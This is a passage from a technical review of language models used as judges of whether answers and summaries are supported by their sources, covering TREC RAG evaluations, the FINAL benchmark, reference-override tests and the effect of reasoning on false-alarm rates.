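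A simple precaution is to have annotators give their own label before they see the model's. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on inferring speakers' attributes from text, did this and then had an expert settle the disagreements. This keeps the independent judgement on record, and the model's label can still reveal something a person overlooked.

### Ranking systems and judging sentences

Agreement looks much better when whole systems are compared. Thakur and colleagues gave each cited sentence 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none, then averaged the points for each system. They call this average "weighted precision", which is different from the precision of a judge's flags. A second score, "weighted recall", divides the points by the number of all sentences in the answer, so uncited sentences lower it.

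They then used Kendall's tau to compare the system ranking from GPT-4o's labels with the one from the assessors' labels. Tau is the share of system pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was above 0.79 for both scores in both conditions. Forty-five systems form 990 pairs, so ignoring ties, a tau of 0.79 means that the rankings agree on about 886 pairs and reverse about 104.

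A judge that disagrees with people on 44% of labels can still produce such a ranking, because much of its error cancels out or affects every system alike. By Collot and colleagues' formula, a judge with GPT-4o's recall and false positive rate would roughly halve the measured gap between two systems but keep their order. With enough sentences per system, chance rarely reverses that order.

The systems at TREC were also easy to tell apart. From-scratch scores ranged from below 0.1 to 0.79, and many of the 990 pairs consisted of a good system and a plainly bad one. Near the top, where systems were close, the order was less stable. GPT-4o ranked the assessors' second-, third- and fourth-placed systems third, fourth and second.

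The argument depends on the judge making similar errors for every system. GPT-4o scored all 45 systems higher than the assessors did, but by varying amounts. It scored ICL-mistral 0.19 higher (0.45 compared with 0.27) and another system less than 0.01 higher. More data wouldn't average out this uneven leniency. If GPT-4o's scores for two systems differ by 0.05, the difference may well come from the judge.

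One system, webis-manual, is an extreme outlier. The assessors gave it 0.08 and GPT-4o gave it 0.70. Leniency is unlikely to explain the gap. The published tables list an average of 1.7 sentences per answer for the assessors and 14.1 for GPT-4o, so the two scores apparently cover different amounts of text.

High rank correlation is good evidence that a judge can rank systems, but weak evidence that any particular flag is right.

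### A third reader for 537 disagreements

So far the assessors' labels have served as the standard. To test those labels, Thakur and colleagues drew 537 disagreements between the assessors and GPT-4o, about 15 from each question, and asked another person to label them from scratch. They also had Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model, label them with the same prompt GPT-4o had received. The table shows how often the new person agreed with the assessors and with GPT-4o, and gives kappa for both the new person and Llama.

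| | From scratch: GPT-4o | From scratch: assessor | Post-editing: GPT-4o | Post-editing: assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third reader, exact matches | 51% | 31% | 52% | 37% |
| Third reader, kappa | 0.29 | −0.03 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, kappa | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.46 | −0.06 |

The third reader sided with GPT-4o more often than with the assessor, and the researchers conclude that a model can be a reliable alternative to a human judge. The result is most striking for post-editing, where the assessors had seen GPT-4o's label and overruled it.

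These kappas come only from pairs on which the first two raters disagreed, so they do not measure general agreement. A third label could match at most one of the two raters. A reader who picked among the three labels at random would match each rater about a third of the time, which is roughly how often this reader matched the from-scratch assessors. Including the 56% of pairs on which person and model agreed would probably have raised both kappas.

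The missing pairs also make the contest look more lopsided than it was. When the first two raters agree, a third reader matches both or neither, so those pairs can't favour either side. In the from-scratch condition, a lead of 20 points on the 44% of pairs in dispute comes to about 9 points over the whole set. (This is approximate, because the researchers took the same number of pairs from each question however many disagreements it had.)

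The third reader's judgments are also open to some doubt. This was one lenient person, who chose "full support" for half of the disputed pairs. The assessors had marked 47% of them "no support", while GPT-4o and Llama both chose "partial support" about half the time. A lenient reader's labels will tend to be closer to those of the more lenient of two raters, whichever rater is correct. Llama's close agreement with GPT-4o mainly suggests that the two models share a tendency. If they overuse the same label, a second model's label adds little evidence that the first is right.

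### Mistakes by the model and by the assessors

Thakur and colleagues read through some of the disputed pairs to see what had gone wrong. They found three recurring errors by GPT-4o:

- It treated related terms as equivalent, for instance police and security specialists.
- It overlooked part of a sentence, especially the end, and so answered "full support" when a final clause had none.
- It answered "partial support" when the passage was on the same theme but supported nothing in the sentence.

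All three make the judge too generous, and the last would help explain the 15.1% cell in the first table. The second is the most worrying for catching a single added detail, since models often add one to the end of an otherwise sound sentence. A prompt that made the judge check the sentence clause by clause might help with this, but this study didn't try one.

The assessors made different errors, some of them from careless reading. They marked "no support" even though the claim was stated outright in the middle or near the end of the passage. In one case, the sentence said that Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated. The passage gave both ages as 19 and called the romance "perfectly age-appropriate". GPT-4o correctly answered "full support".

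At other times an assessor marked "full support" for a sentence that the passage did not support at all. Thakur and colleagues suspect that the assessor was relying on memory of the topic. If so, the assessor made the same mistake as a model judge that accepts a true but unsupported detail, which is easy to do with a celebrity's well-known relationships.

At least one of the corrections is open to dispute. A sentence claimed that "some partners" had reportedly taken advantage of Swift's naivety, but the part of the passage that the paper quotes describes one partner. GPT-4o labelled the sentence "partial support", which the paper counts as a mistake. The label looks defensible on a strict reading, because the plural goes beyond the source. The prompt doesn't specify how strictly to judge such differences.

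### Newer judges

Judges newer than GPT-4o also show a gap between averages and single verdicts. In *Unjamming Deferrals*, Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that answers students' questions about postponing exams. Three people and GPT-5.4 rated how well its answers were grounded in the university's policy documents, on a scale from 0 to 2. GPT-5.4 was given a few-shot prompt with three scored examples.

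The judge gave the same score as the human consensus on 28 of 39 answers, and linear-weighted kappa was 0.40. The averages were still close, at 1.632 for the people and 1.667 for the judge, because the 11 mismatches went in both directions and almost cancelled out.

Most answers received full marks, which lowers kappa, but this doesn't explain the judge's lower agreement. The three people's scores were subject to the same imbalance, and their weighted kappa with one another still averaged 0.87.

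Farinas and colleagues repeated the test with a version of the chatbot that ran the same underlying model at full numerical precision. The judge matched people on 29 of 39 answers, with a kappa of 0.389. The people also agreed less among themselves, with Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, falling from 0.894 to 0.661. Unclear cases may therefore explain some of the judge's shortfall in the second test. With 39 answers, the estimates are rough. They are close to GPT-4o's weighted kappa of about 0.43 at TREC, but this doesn't show that judges have failed to improve, because the answers, scales and prompts all differ.

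TREC repeated its support comparison in 2025. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, used GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, and compared its labels with those of NIST assessors on 17 longer questions. The rankings of systems again agreed well, but scores for single questions agreed less closely. The model again gave nearly every system a higher score than the assessors did. One system built on GPT-5 scored 0.41 with the assessors and 0.68 with GPT-OSS. A judge trained to reason can evidently be lenient too, but the paper doesn't report agreement on single sentences, which would be needed for a comparison with GPT-4o.

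In a separate TREC track on reports drawn from news in four languages, people labeled citations without any model suggestions. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) compared these labels with the output of an automatic scorer based on Llama 3 70B. When systems were ranked by their share of supported sentences, Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.663. At the level of single topics, the scores correlated at only 0.440. The scorer marked far too many sentences as supported. For one system it marked 96%, against 56% in the mainly human evaluation.

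The same track also produced a more encouraging result. An error in assigning the work left 7,961 of 25,032 sentence–document pairs without a human label, so the organisers used GPT-5 Mini to label them. They first tested the model on a balanced sample of 1,000 pairs that people had labelled. Its precision was 0.815 and its recall 0.814, which implies that it accepted about as many pairs as the assessors did. Language-model judges therefore aren't always lenient, though this one still disagreed with people on many pairs. Lawrie and colleagues report a similar level of agreement when they spot-checked the assessors' work themselves.

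The 2026 track adds little to this comparison so far. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) reports that the RAG track's guidelines still include citation support, but the official results for its answers list coverage of key facts and human preferences, with no support score. The results in *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) list the same two measures and also lack a support score. In the RMIT results, GPT-6.1 Sol decided which key facts each answer covered, which tests completeness rather than whether the cited sources support the answer.

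## Finding each unsupported detail: three prompts on the FINAL benchmark

The tests so far gave one label to a whole summary or sentence, so a judge could get full marks on the Apollo answer without noticing the unsupported detail about Florida. In 2025, Peisakhovsky and colleagues instead asked judges to list every unsupported detail and checked each entry. They tested four models from 2024, none of them a reasoning model: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B.

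### How the benchmark works

Each item in the FINAL benchmark pairs a news text with a summary. The judge describes in its own words each detail in the summary that the text does not support. Peisakhovsky and colleagues chose free descriptions because simpler formats lose information. In one of their examples, police investigate the company Philips and let it carry on trading, but in the summary they order Amazon to cease operations. If the judge only marked that claim as false, readers wouldn't know whether the company, the authority or the order was wrong.

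The summaries came from DeFacto, an earlier dataset in which people had explained what was wrong with each one. The researchers drew 1,650 items and rewrote the explanations as separate errors. The model-assisted search described earlier, in which GPT-4o proposed candidate errors, then raised the number of known errors from 1,627 to 2,131. The researchers removed 64 summaries that were almost entirely invented and 181 for which they couldn't decide whether a candidate was an error. In one case, they couldn't settle whether an accident that put people in hospital was "serious". Of the remaining 1,405 summaries, 1,121 contain at least one error, and about 45% contain more than one.

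A second model, again GPT-4o, scores the judges by comparing each judge's list of errors with the correct list. It pairs entries about the same part of the summary, even if they give different reasons why that part is wrong, and leaves vague entries unmatched. A judge that lists one error twice gets credit for it once, and the repeat lowers its precision.

The correct list for the Apollo answer has two entries, Florida and the moonwalk. Suppose a judge lists the moonwalk and the answer's failure to name the crew. It has found one of the two errors, so its recall is 50%, and one of its two entries is correct, so its precision is also 50%.

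People did the same matching for all four models on 140 summaries set aside for development. GPT-4o's pairings had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.92 against theirs, so scoring mistakes should distort the results only slightly. A bigger concern is that GPT-4o proposed candidate errors and scored the lists, but was also one of the judges being tested. That could have favoured it, though Claude still scored higher.

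### What examples and reasoning changed

The plain prompt defines an error as information in the summary that cannot be verified from the text. It tells the judge to ignore omissions and asks for a short list. The few-shot prompt adds three solved cases, and the chain-of-thought prompt asks the judge to think step by step before giving its list. Peisakhovsky and colleagues did not test a detailed guideline prompt.

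Each cell gives recall, precision and F1, in that order. The average precisions are calculated from the four rows above them.

| Judge | No examples | With examples | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.35 / 0.70 / 0.47 | 0.56 / 0.59 / 0.57 | 0.51 / 0.68 / 0.59 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.26 / 0.78 / 0.40 | 0.44 / 0.74 / 0.56 | 0.67 / 0.66 / 0.67 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.49 / 0.46 / 0.48 | 0.39 / 0.66 / 0.49 | 0.54 / 0.62 / 0.57 |
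| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.53 / 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.48 / 0.57 / 0.52 | 0.54 / 0.59 / 0.56 |
| Average | 0.41 / 0.61 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.64 / 0.54 | 0.57 / 0.64 / 0.60 |

Chain-of-thought prompting gave every model its best F1. On average, it raised recall by 16 points over the plain prompt and precision by about 3. Even so, the best judge missed a third of the errors, and a third of the details it flagged were not errors.

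Claude improved the most, but its precision fell. For every 100 real errors, it found 26 and raised about 7 false alarms with the plain prompt, and found 67 and raised about 35 with the reasoning prompt. That tradeoff would suit an editor who reads every flag, but perhaps not a system that deletes flagged text automatically.

The other models did not show the same tradeoff. With the plain prompt, Gemini and Llama listed about 106 entries for every 100 real errors, GPT-4o listed 50 and Claude 33. With reasoning, all four listed between 75 and 102. On this benchmark, reasoning made GPT-4o and Claude list more entries and Gemini and Llama list fewer, so it didn't make all the judges stricter or all of them more lenient.

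The appendix gives some reason to doubt that reasoning accounts for the whole gain. Peisakhovsky and colleagues wrote two versions of each prompt and, for each model, kept the one with the higher F1 on the 140 development summaries. This makes it less likely that one unlucky phrase decided the result, but two judges in the same column may have received different prompts. One chain-of-thought version does little more than ask the judge to think step by step. The other tells the judge to split the summary into statements and check each one, which is a form of claim decomposition.

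The solved cases in the few-shot prompt also show the judge what counts as an error, as well as the output format. In one of them, a house burns down in Forest Gate and the summary places the fire in "east London". Forest Gate is in east London, but the model answer lists this as an error because the text doesn't mention east London. The case shows the judge that a true detail can still be an error, which is the rule needed for Florida. GPT-4o and Claude found many more errors with these examples, but Gemini and Llama found fewer.

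### Asking for a verdict before the list

Peisakhovsky and colleagues tried having the judge first decide whether a summary contained any errors, then asking for a list only if it did. The yes-or-no question closely followed the chain-of-thought prompt Luo and colleagues had used in 2023, and the judge still reasoned before its verdict. Average precision rose from 0.64 to 0.76, but recall fell from 0.57 to 0.42 and F1 from 0.60 to 0.54.

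The second step used the same list prompt as before, so the lost recall comes from summaries that the models called consistent at the first step. Those summaries contained roughly a quarter of the errors that the models could find.

Peisakhovsky and colleagues suggest that having to find every error leads to a more thorough analysis. The two questions may also set different thresholds. A single added first name is enough to be listed as an error, but a judge asked about the summary as a whole may still call it faithful because everything else is right.

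In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) found a similar gap in fact-checking between what judges can detect and the verdicts they give. Four recent models judged 150 claims that had evidence on both sides. They could label these claims "conflicting", but chose "supports" or "refutes" between 21% and 48% of the time. When Xu asked two of the models in a fresh conversation whether the evidence pointed both ways, they recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the claims they had got wrong. Having the judge break the evidence down first reduced these errors, but partly because it then labelled one-sided evidence as conflicting. Listing errors on FINAL similarly lowered precision.

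A list of unsupported details can also supply the verdict, if a summary counts as unfaithful whenever the list has any entries. As described earlier, this gave a higher F1 than asking for the verdict directly. But about 80% of the summaries in FINAL contain an error, so a judge that flagged every summary would have an F1 of about 0.89. Such data favour methods that flag more. If only one summary in ten were unfaithful, false alarms would matter much more, and the direct question might well do better.

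Peisakhovsky and colleagues also replaced each judge's first verdict with the correct label, so that it listed errors only for summaries that contained them. Average F1 rose to 0.63. Most of the difficulty is therefore in finding the unsupported details within a faulty summary.

In a last variation, they told the judges that these summaries contained errors and removed the option to answer "None". Average recall rose only from 0.57 to 0.58, while precision fell from about 0.72 to 0.67. GPT-4o's recall rose 4 points but its precision fell 7, and Claude's scores did not change. Telling the judges to expect errors mostly produced more false alarms, so they evidently weren't missing errors just because they treated the summary as sound by default.

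### What the judges flagged by mistake

To see what the false alarms were, the researchers read 100 from each model and sorted them into five kinds:

- **Missed deduction:** the judge flags something that follows from the source, such as the landing on 20 July in the Apollo answer.
- **Omission:** it flags something the summary leaves out, such as the crew's names.
- **Overlooked information:** it flags something the source states outright.
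- **Overly literal reading:** it objects to a harmless change of wording, such as "lifted off" for "launched".
- **Invention:** it describes a problem that appears in neither text.

The most common errors were failing to make deductions and penalizing omissions. Unsurprisingly, judges struggled with details the source only implies. Penalizing omissions is odder, because the prompts covered only facts in the summary. In 2023, ChatGPT made the same mistake when it gave a faithful summary the lowest possible score for leaving things out.

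Some of the instructions could have been clearer, though. The plain and few-shot prompts explicitly tell the judge to ignore omissions, but the chain-of-thought prompts don't. One asks for facts in the summary that the text cannot verify, and the other for "what is wrong in the summary". Peisakhovsky and colleagues do not say which prompts produced the false alarms they read. An explicit rule about omissions takes only one sentence, so it is worth including in a chain-of-thought prompt too.

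### True details that the judges let through

The researchers also read 150 missed errors from each model. They used four categories, shown here with examples based on the Apollo passage.

| Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|
| True detail that the source does not contain | Apollo 11 lifted off from Florida |
| False detail that the source does not contain | Apollo 11 lifted off from Texas |
| Detail from the source, altered | Apollo 11 launched on 26 July |
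| Details from the source, wrongly combined | Armstrong and Aldrin landed on 16 July |

True but unsupported details were the most common kind of miss for all four models. They made up 102 of GPT-4o's 150 misses, while false details absent from the source made up 17.

These counts alone don't show that true details are harder to catch. Summaries may contain more of them, and they would then make up most of the misses even if judges caught every kind equally often. Two further tests on GPT-4o address this.

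The first checked whether the model's knowledge covered the unsupported details it had failed to flag. Annotators turned each detail into a question and answer, for example the date on which Neil Armstrong first walked on the Moon and "July 20th 1969". GPT-4o then assessed whether the answer was correct, in 20 runs, with the order of the options reversed in half of them. For the true details, the estimated probability that it would call the answer correct was mostly close to 1, so its knowledge did cover most of them.

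In the second test, annotators replaced each true detail with a similar but false one. For example, if a summary correctly placed a protest in London but the source named no city, they might change London to another British city. GPT-4o caught 88.1% of the false versions, although it had missed all of the originals.

The source supported neither version of the detail, so a judge that compared the summary only with the source should have flagged both. The difference is strong evidence that GPT-4o failed to flag some details because they matched information from its training. It probably overstates the effect, however. GPT-4o might have caught some of the original details on a second attempt, and the researchers don't report such a rerun. Some of the substitutes may also have contradicted other details in the text, such as Manchester given as the location of a fire in Forest Gate, London.

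The 88.1% also doesn't measure how well the judge reads its source. GPT-4o may have caught many of the false details because they conflicted with its memory, and the same reliance on memory made it miss the true but unsupported ones. Both effects should largely disappear on a company's internal documents, where the model has no relevant memory. Its results on famous people and events may therefore be a poor guide to its performance there.

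For the Apollo answer, a judge like GPT-4o would probably accept "Florida" and flag "Texas", even though the passage supports neither. Accepting "Florida" may be fine if the check is only meant to keep falsehoods away from readers. It matters more if the answer is supposed to show what a particular document contains, or if the judge's knowledge is out of date. A judge that has learned a detail wrongly could also approve the same mistake in another model's answer.

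In *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether judges can tell true additions from false ones. They inserted short descriptions after names in correct news summaries. For example, "Belfast" might be followed by "a city of the United Kingdom", which is true, or "a city in America", which is false. Judges then sorted 1,336 summaries into those with no addition, a true one or a false one. GPT-4o's macro F1 was about 0.46 whether the prompt was plain, included examples or used chain-of-thought. Guessing scored 0.32.

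Qi and colleagues read 30 of the errors GPT-4o made with the chain-of-thought prompt. In 19 of them, GPT-4o labelled an added detail as not a hallucination, either because it relied on its own knowledge or because it treated the detail as coming from the source. In another 9, it wrongly labelled the addition false. Those 9 are mistakes about the world rather than the source, so the low F1 understates how well GPT-4o can judge faithfulness alone. The additions are also mild, and many readers would not object to one that says where Belfast is.

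### Sources that contradict what the judge knows

Researchers noticed the underlying problem before they studied it in judges. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) named it "attestation bias". *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) explains that a model that classifies a statement as true is likely to also classify it as implied by a text, regardless of the text.

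In FINAL, the source doesn't mention most of these details. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested the harder case in which the source contradicts the judge's prior knowledge. In *Judging Against the Reference*, they had 13 models grade answers to factual questions against reference answers, many of which they had replaced with wrong ones. For example, they changed Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* from "Shere Khan" to "Bing Russell". A judge that follows the reference must then accept "Bing Russell" and reject "Shere Khan".

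The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on SciQ, a set of science questions, with replacements drawn at random from other questions.

| Judge | Original reference | Replaced: rejects the true answer | Replaced: accepts the matching answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 85.5 | 14.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8 | 81.2 | 32.1 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 91.8 | 98.8 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 | 83.9 | 14.7 |
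| Qwen-3-30B-think | 99.0 | 74.6 | 94.4 |

GPT-4o rejected 86% of the answers that matched the replaced reference. Its knowledge led it to reject answers that the reference supported, whereas in FINAL it led the model to accept details that the source did not support.

A control test makes it unlikely that the replacements merely confused the judges. When Lee and colleagues used a judge's own wrong answer as the new reference, the judge's accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy dropped only when the reference conflicted with what the judge would have answered.

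The random replacements are absurd, and a careful person shown "Bing Russell" as Mowgli's enemy might also suspect a mistake in the answer key. Lee and colleagues therefore also tested plausible wrong answers, such as "glaciers" instead of "volcanoes" for what makes up Iceland. Averaged over four datasets, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 13.6 points with the plausible replacements and 36.5 points with the random ones. The smaller drop is probably the better guide to real documents, which are more often outdated or mistaken than nonsensical.

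GPT-5 had little trouble in either version. The reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B also accepted far more of the matching answers than the ordinary version, but it wrongly accepted 25% of the true answers that the reference contradicted, compared with 16% for the ordinary version. Wrongly accepting those answers is the error most like accepting Florida, and training a model to reason evidently doesn't always reduce it.

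Weaker judges can still reject a good source. In *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026) used judges to decide which new claims another model should learn. The judges rejected some genuine updates that a trusted source supported, because the updates contradicted the judges' existing beliefs.

To keep GPT-4o from relying on outside knowledge, Lee and colleagues told it to grade by the reference alone and not to let outside knowledge or personal beliefs override it. They also tried labelled examples with replaced references, and chain-of-thought. The table shows how many points of accuracy GPT-4o lost when the reference changed, averaged over the four datasets.

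| Prompt | Random replacement | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.5 | 13.6 |
| Ignore outside knowledge | 24.2 | 12.3 |
| Labelled examples | 34.2 | 16.0 |
| Chain-of-thought | 39.3 | 7.6 |

The instruction removed about a third of the loss with random replacements but only a tenth with plausible ones. Reasoning nearly halved the loss with plausible replacements, but with random ones it increased the loss on three of the four datasets.

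Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. In all of them, GPT-4o had relied on its own knowledge instead of the reference. In the Mowgli case, it wrote that the reference was incorrect, that the answer repeated the error and that the right answer was Shere Khan, and then marked the answer wrong. Its facts were right, but the prompt had asked it to judge the answer against the reference.

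These were short answers to factual questions, so the figures may not carry over to summaries or long RAG answers. Lee and colleagues also did not combine the instruction with step-by-step reasoning. Combining them seems the natural thing to try for a detail like Florida, because the judge would know from the instruction that being true is not enough and could look for the detail in the passage while reasoning.

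## Reasoning switched on and off: accuracy and false alarms

On FINAL, GPT-4o and Claude found more errors with reasoning but also raised more false alarms. How useful this is depends on how many false alarms the user can accept. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, fixed the false-alarm rate in advance. Reasoning made nearly all of the study's judges more accurate overall. But when the judges could flag only 1% of the faithful answers, they caught fewer unfaithful ones with reasoning than without.

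The ten judges tested all date from 2025 or earlier. Five were ordinary models (two sizes of Llama 3 and three of Qwen2.5). Three were reasoning models: QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from (trained to imitate) the larger DeepSeek-R1. The last two, Lynx-8B and Lynx-70B, are Llama models fine-tuned to detect unfaithful answers. The test data came from HaluBench, which combines six question-answering datasets. Each item has a question, a source passage and an answer.

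The published prompts are brief guideline prompts that define faithfulness in a few short rules. The rules are the same with and without reasoning. The researchers switched reasoning on in ordinary models by telling them to write out their reasons before the verdict. Reasoning models do this by default, so the researchers switched it off by starting the reply with an empty thinking section, as if the model had already finished thinking.

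### From PASS or FAIL to a score

Before a language model writes a word, it assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Chegini and colleagues recorded the probabilities each judge assigned to PASS (faithful) and FAIL (unfaithful) just before its verdict. With reasoning on, they did this after the judge had finished reasoning. The score is the probability of FAIL divided by the sum of the two. For example, if a judge assigns 0.60 to FAIL and 0.36 to PASS for the Apollo answer, with the other 0.04 spread over unrelated words, the score is 0.60 / 0.96, or 0.625.

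By default, an answer is flagged if it scores above 0.5, but the user can change that threshold. At 0.9, the Apollo answer would pass. To hold false alarms to 1%, the researchers set the threshold so that at most 1% of the faithful answers in a labelled test set score above it. Recall at a 1% false positive rate is the share of unfaithful answers that score above the same threshold.

This measure is demanding and noisy. Going by the published percentages, four of the six datasets have 500 faithful answers each, so only five in each are allowed above the threshold, and a few answers determine the result.

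It is also sensitive to wrong labels. Suppose annotators overlooked an error in six of those 500 answers and the judge gives all six a score of 0.99. The threshold then has to rise to 0.99, which removes many correct flags. Seo and colleagues found that wrong labels are common enough for this to happen. It would hurt a judge that finds more of the overlooked errors, which may explain some of the loss from reasoning.

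### Ten judges on six datasets

Each cell gives the result without reasoning, then with it, in per cent. The averages weight each dataset by its size.

| Judge | Accuracy | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 5% | Recall at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 58.0 → 55.4 | 3.0 → 2.1 | 14.6 → 9.6 | 29.3 → 24.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.2 → 73.1 | 29.0 → 20.9 | 44.1 → 43.9 | 58.6 → 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.7 → 79.1 | 46.1 → 28.2 | 59.4 → 53.7 | 71.4 → 73.0 |
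| Qwen2.5-14B | 78.8 → 80.3 | 46.1 → 38.0 | 59.4 → 61.9 | 71.6 → 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.7 → 83.8 | 51.0 → 32.6 | 64.1 → 65.4 | 76.9 → 79.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 81.4 → 85.8 | 51.8 → 39.2 | 65.6 → 69.1 | 77.4 → 84.8 |
| K2-Think | 83.1 → 85.7 | 54.4 → 53.3 | 69.6 → 68.2 | 81.5 → 86.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 81.4 → 85.0 | 51.3 → 35.0 | 65.9 → 66.0 | 77.9 → 84.2 |
| Lynx-8B | 71.9 → 83.0 | 46.5 → 35.4 | 59.0 → 60.5 | 71.6 → 77.9 |
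| Lynx-70B | 76.4 → 86.5 | 56.0 → 52.7 | 69.1 → 68.5 | 81.9 → 81.1 |

Reasoning raised accuracy for nine of the ten judges and lowered recall at 1% for all ten. At 5%, recall was similar with and without reasoning for most judges, and at 15% it was usually higher with reasoning. The Lynx-70B row needs some caution because its recall figures for the FinanceBench dataset are identical to those for Lynx-8B, which looks like a copying error.

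The paper's introduction leads with a much larger fall in recall, from 40.0% to 13.8%. That figure is from a different task, in which a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B classified user prompts and chatbot replies as safe or unsafe. On faithfulness, recall for Lynx-8B, the fine-tuned judge of the same size, fell from 46.5% to 35.4%.

The averages also depend heavily on HaluEval, which supplies about two thirds of the items and on which most judges lost a lot of recall. The next table gives two judges' results on each dataset, again without and then with reasoning.

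| Dataset | QwQ-32B: accuracy | QwQ-32B: recall at 1% | Lynx-8B: accuracy | Lynx-8B: recall at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 84.8 → 86.1 | 66.2 → 45.9 | 72.8 → 84.2 | 55.6 → 43.5 |
| CovidQA | 85.1 → 94.8 | 26.6 → 70.6 | 91.3 → 95.7 | 68.8 → 57.4 |
| PubMedQA | 89.6 → 83.7 | 54.0 → 23.6 | 68.3 → 86.7 | 28.0 → 20.6 |
| DROP | 54.7 → 80.4 | 7.0 → 6.4 | 51.0 → 65.7 | 4.0 → 3.0 |
| FinanceBench | 60.2 → 89.5 | 10.2 → 15.8 | 53.9 → 69.9 | 7.8 → 5.0 |
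| RAGTruth | 83.6 → 77.8 | 14.4 → 10.6 | 88.0 → 85.7 | 30.6 → 6.9 |

If every dataset counts equally, QwQ-32B's recall at 1% is 29.7% without reasoning and 28.8% with it, and the distilled DeepSeek model scores about 30% either way. The loss for these two reasoning models therefore comes mostly from HaluEval. Lynx-8B still loses about 10 points with reasoning, falling from 32.5% to 22.7%.

The clearest exception is CovidQA, where reasoning raised QwQ-32B's recall from 26.6% to 70.6%. Chegini and colleagues point out that QwQ-32B with reasoning wrongly flagged only 2.4% of CovidQA's faithful answers at the default threshold, so a limit of 1% affected it little. The other two reasoning models and the two larger Qwen2.5 models also did better on CovidQA with reasoning. A low default rate can't be the whole explanation, because Lynx-8B wrongly flagged only 4.2% and still did better without reasoning.

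On DROP and FinanceBench, the 1% limit on false positives hides how much reasoning helps. Without reasoning, QwQ-32B was barely better than guessing on DROP, which is unsurprising for questions that need arithmetic. But at the 1% limit, it caught at most 16% of the errors on either dataset, with or without reasoning. With 15% false positives allowed on FinanceBench, it caught 92.0% of the errors with reasoning and 29.6% without.

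Reasoning did less well on RAGTruth, where it made eight of the ten judges less accurate, including QwQ-32B and K2-Think. Accuracy is a poor guide here, since the published figures imply that only about 18% of the answers are unfaithful. QwQ-32B ranked the answers better with reasoning, and its AUROC rose from 0.834 to 0.867. But at the default threshold it wrongly flagged 23% of the faithful answers.

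### What the false alarms cost

Suppose a company checks 10,000 answers, of which 500 (5%) are unfaithful. With reasoning on and the default threshold, Lynx-8B averaged 82.9% recall and a 17.3% false positive rate. The table applies these averages, and those at the stricter threshold, to the 10,000 answers.

| Setting | Errors caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
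| Reasoning, default threshold | 415 | 1,644 | 20% |
| Reasoning, 1% false positives | 177 | 95 | 65% |
| No reasoning, 1% false positives | 232 | 95 | 71% |

At the default threshold, about one flag in five is correct. At the stricter threshold, about two in three are correct, but the judge misses 323 of the 500 errors. Switching reasoning off lets it catch 55 of those missed errors without adding a false alarm.

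A company that regenerates every flagged answer would probably want one of the strict settings, because at the default threshold it would mostly be replacing good answers. A law firm whose staff reread each flagged answer might well prefer the default.

Results in practice would probably be worse than the strict rows suggest, because each dataset's threshold was set using the labels of the same answers on which recall was measured. A company would have to set its threshold on old answers, and that threshold might not hold for new ones. It would also need several hundred answers known to be faithful, because 1% of a small sample is less than one answer.

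### Confident mistakes

Chegini and colleagues attribute this to reasoning pushing scores towards 0 and 1, even when the verdict is wrong. For example, a judge without reasoning might score a false alarm at 0.70 and a real error at 0.85, so a threshold of 0.75 would separate them. If reasoning moves both scores to 0.99, no threshold can separate them.

Their most detailed evidence comes from the safety task. With reasoning, the fine-tuned classifier put most of its scores below 0.1 or above 0.9, but without it, many were between 0.3 and 0.7. The researchers also interrupted the reasoning after each token (a word or part of a word) and read the score. For one harmless prompt, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% as the reasoning went on. They repeated this on the faithfulness data with Llama-3-8B, averaging over answers that it wrongly flagged, and the score again rose steadily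 towards certainty.

That average was bound to rise somewhat because it includes only answers that ended as false alarms, all of which had to finish with scores above 0.5. A comparison with correctly flagged answers would show whether reasoning raises confidence more for mistakes than for correct verdicts, or by a similar amount for both.

The explanation is still plausible. Once a judge has written that the passage never mentions Florida, it will almost certainly answer FAIL, provided that its verdict follows from its written reasons, which it doesn't always. The probability of the verdict then mainly measures whether the verdict fits the reasoning, and the reasoning could be wrong. Running the judge several times and counting the verdicts, as Friel and Sanyal did with ChainPoll, might reveal more of its uncertainty, but Chegini and colleagues did not test this.

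The method of switching reasoning off could also have affected the results. Lynx's developers trained it to reason, so giving a direct verdict is an unfamiliar format for it. This may explain part of its 11-point gain in accuracy with reasoning, but it can't explain the loss at 1%, where Lynx-8B did better in the unfamiliar format.

### Averaging the two scores, and two remedies tested only on safety

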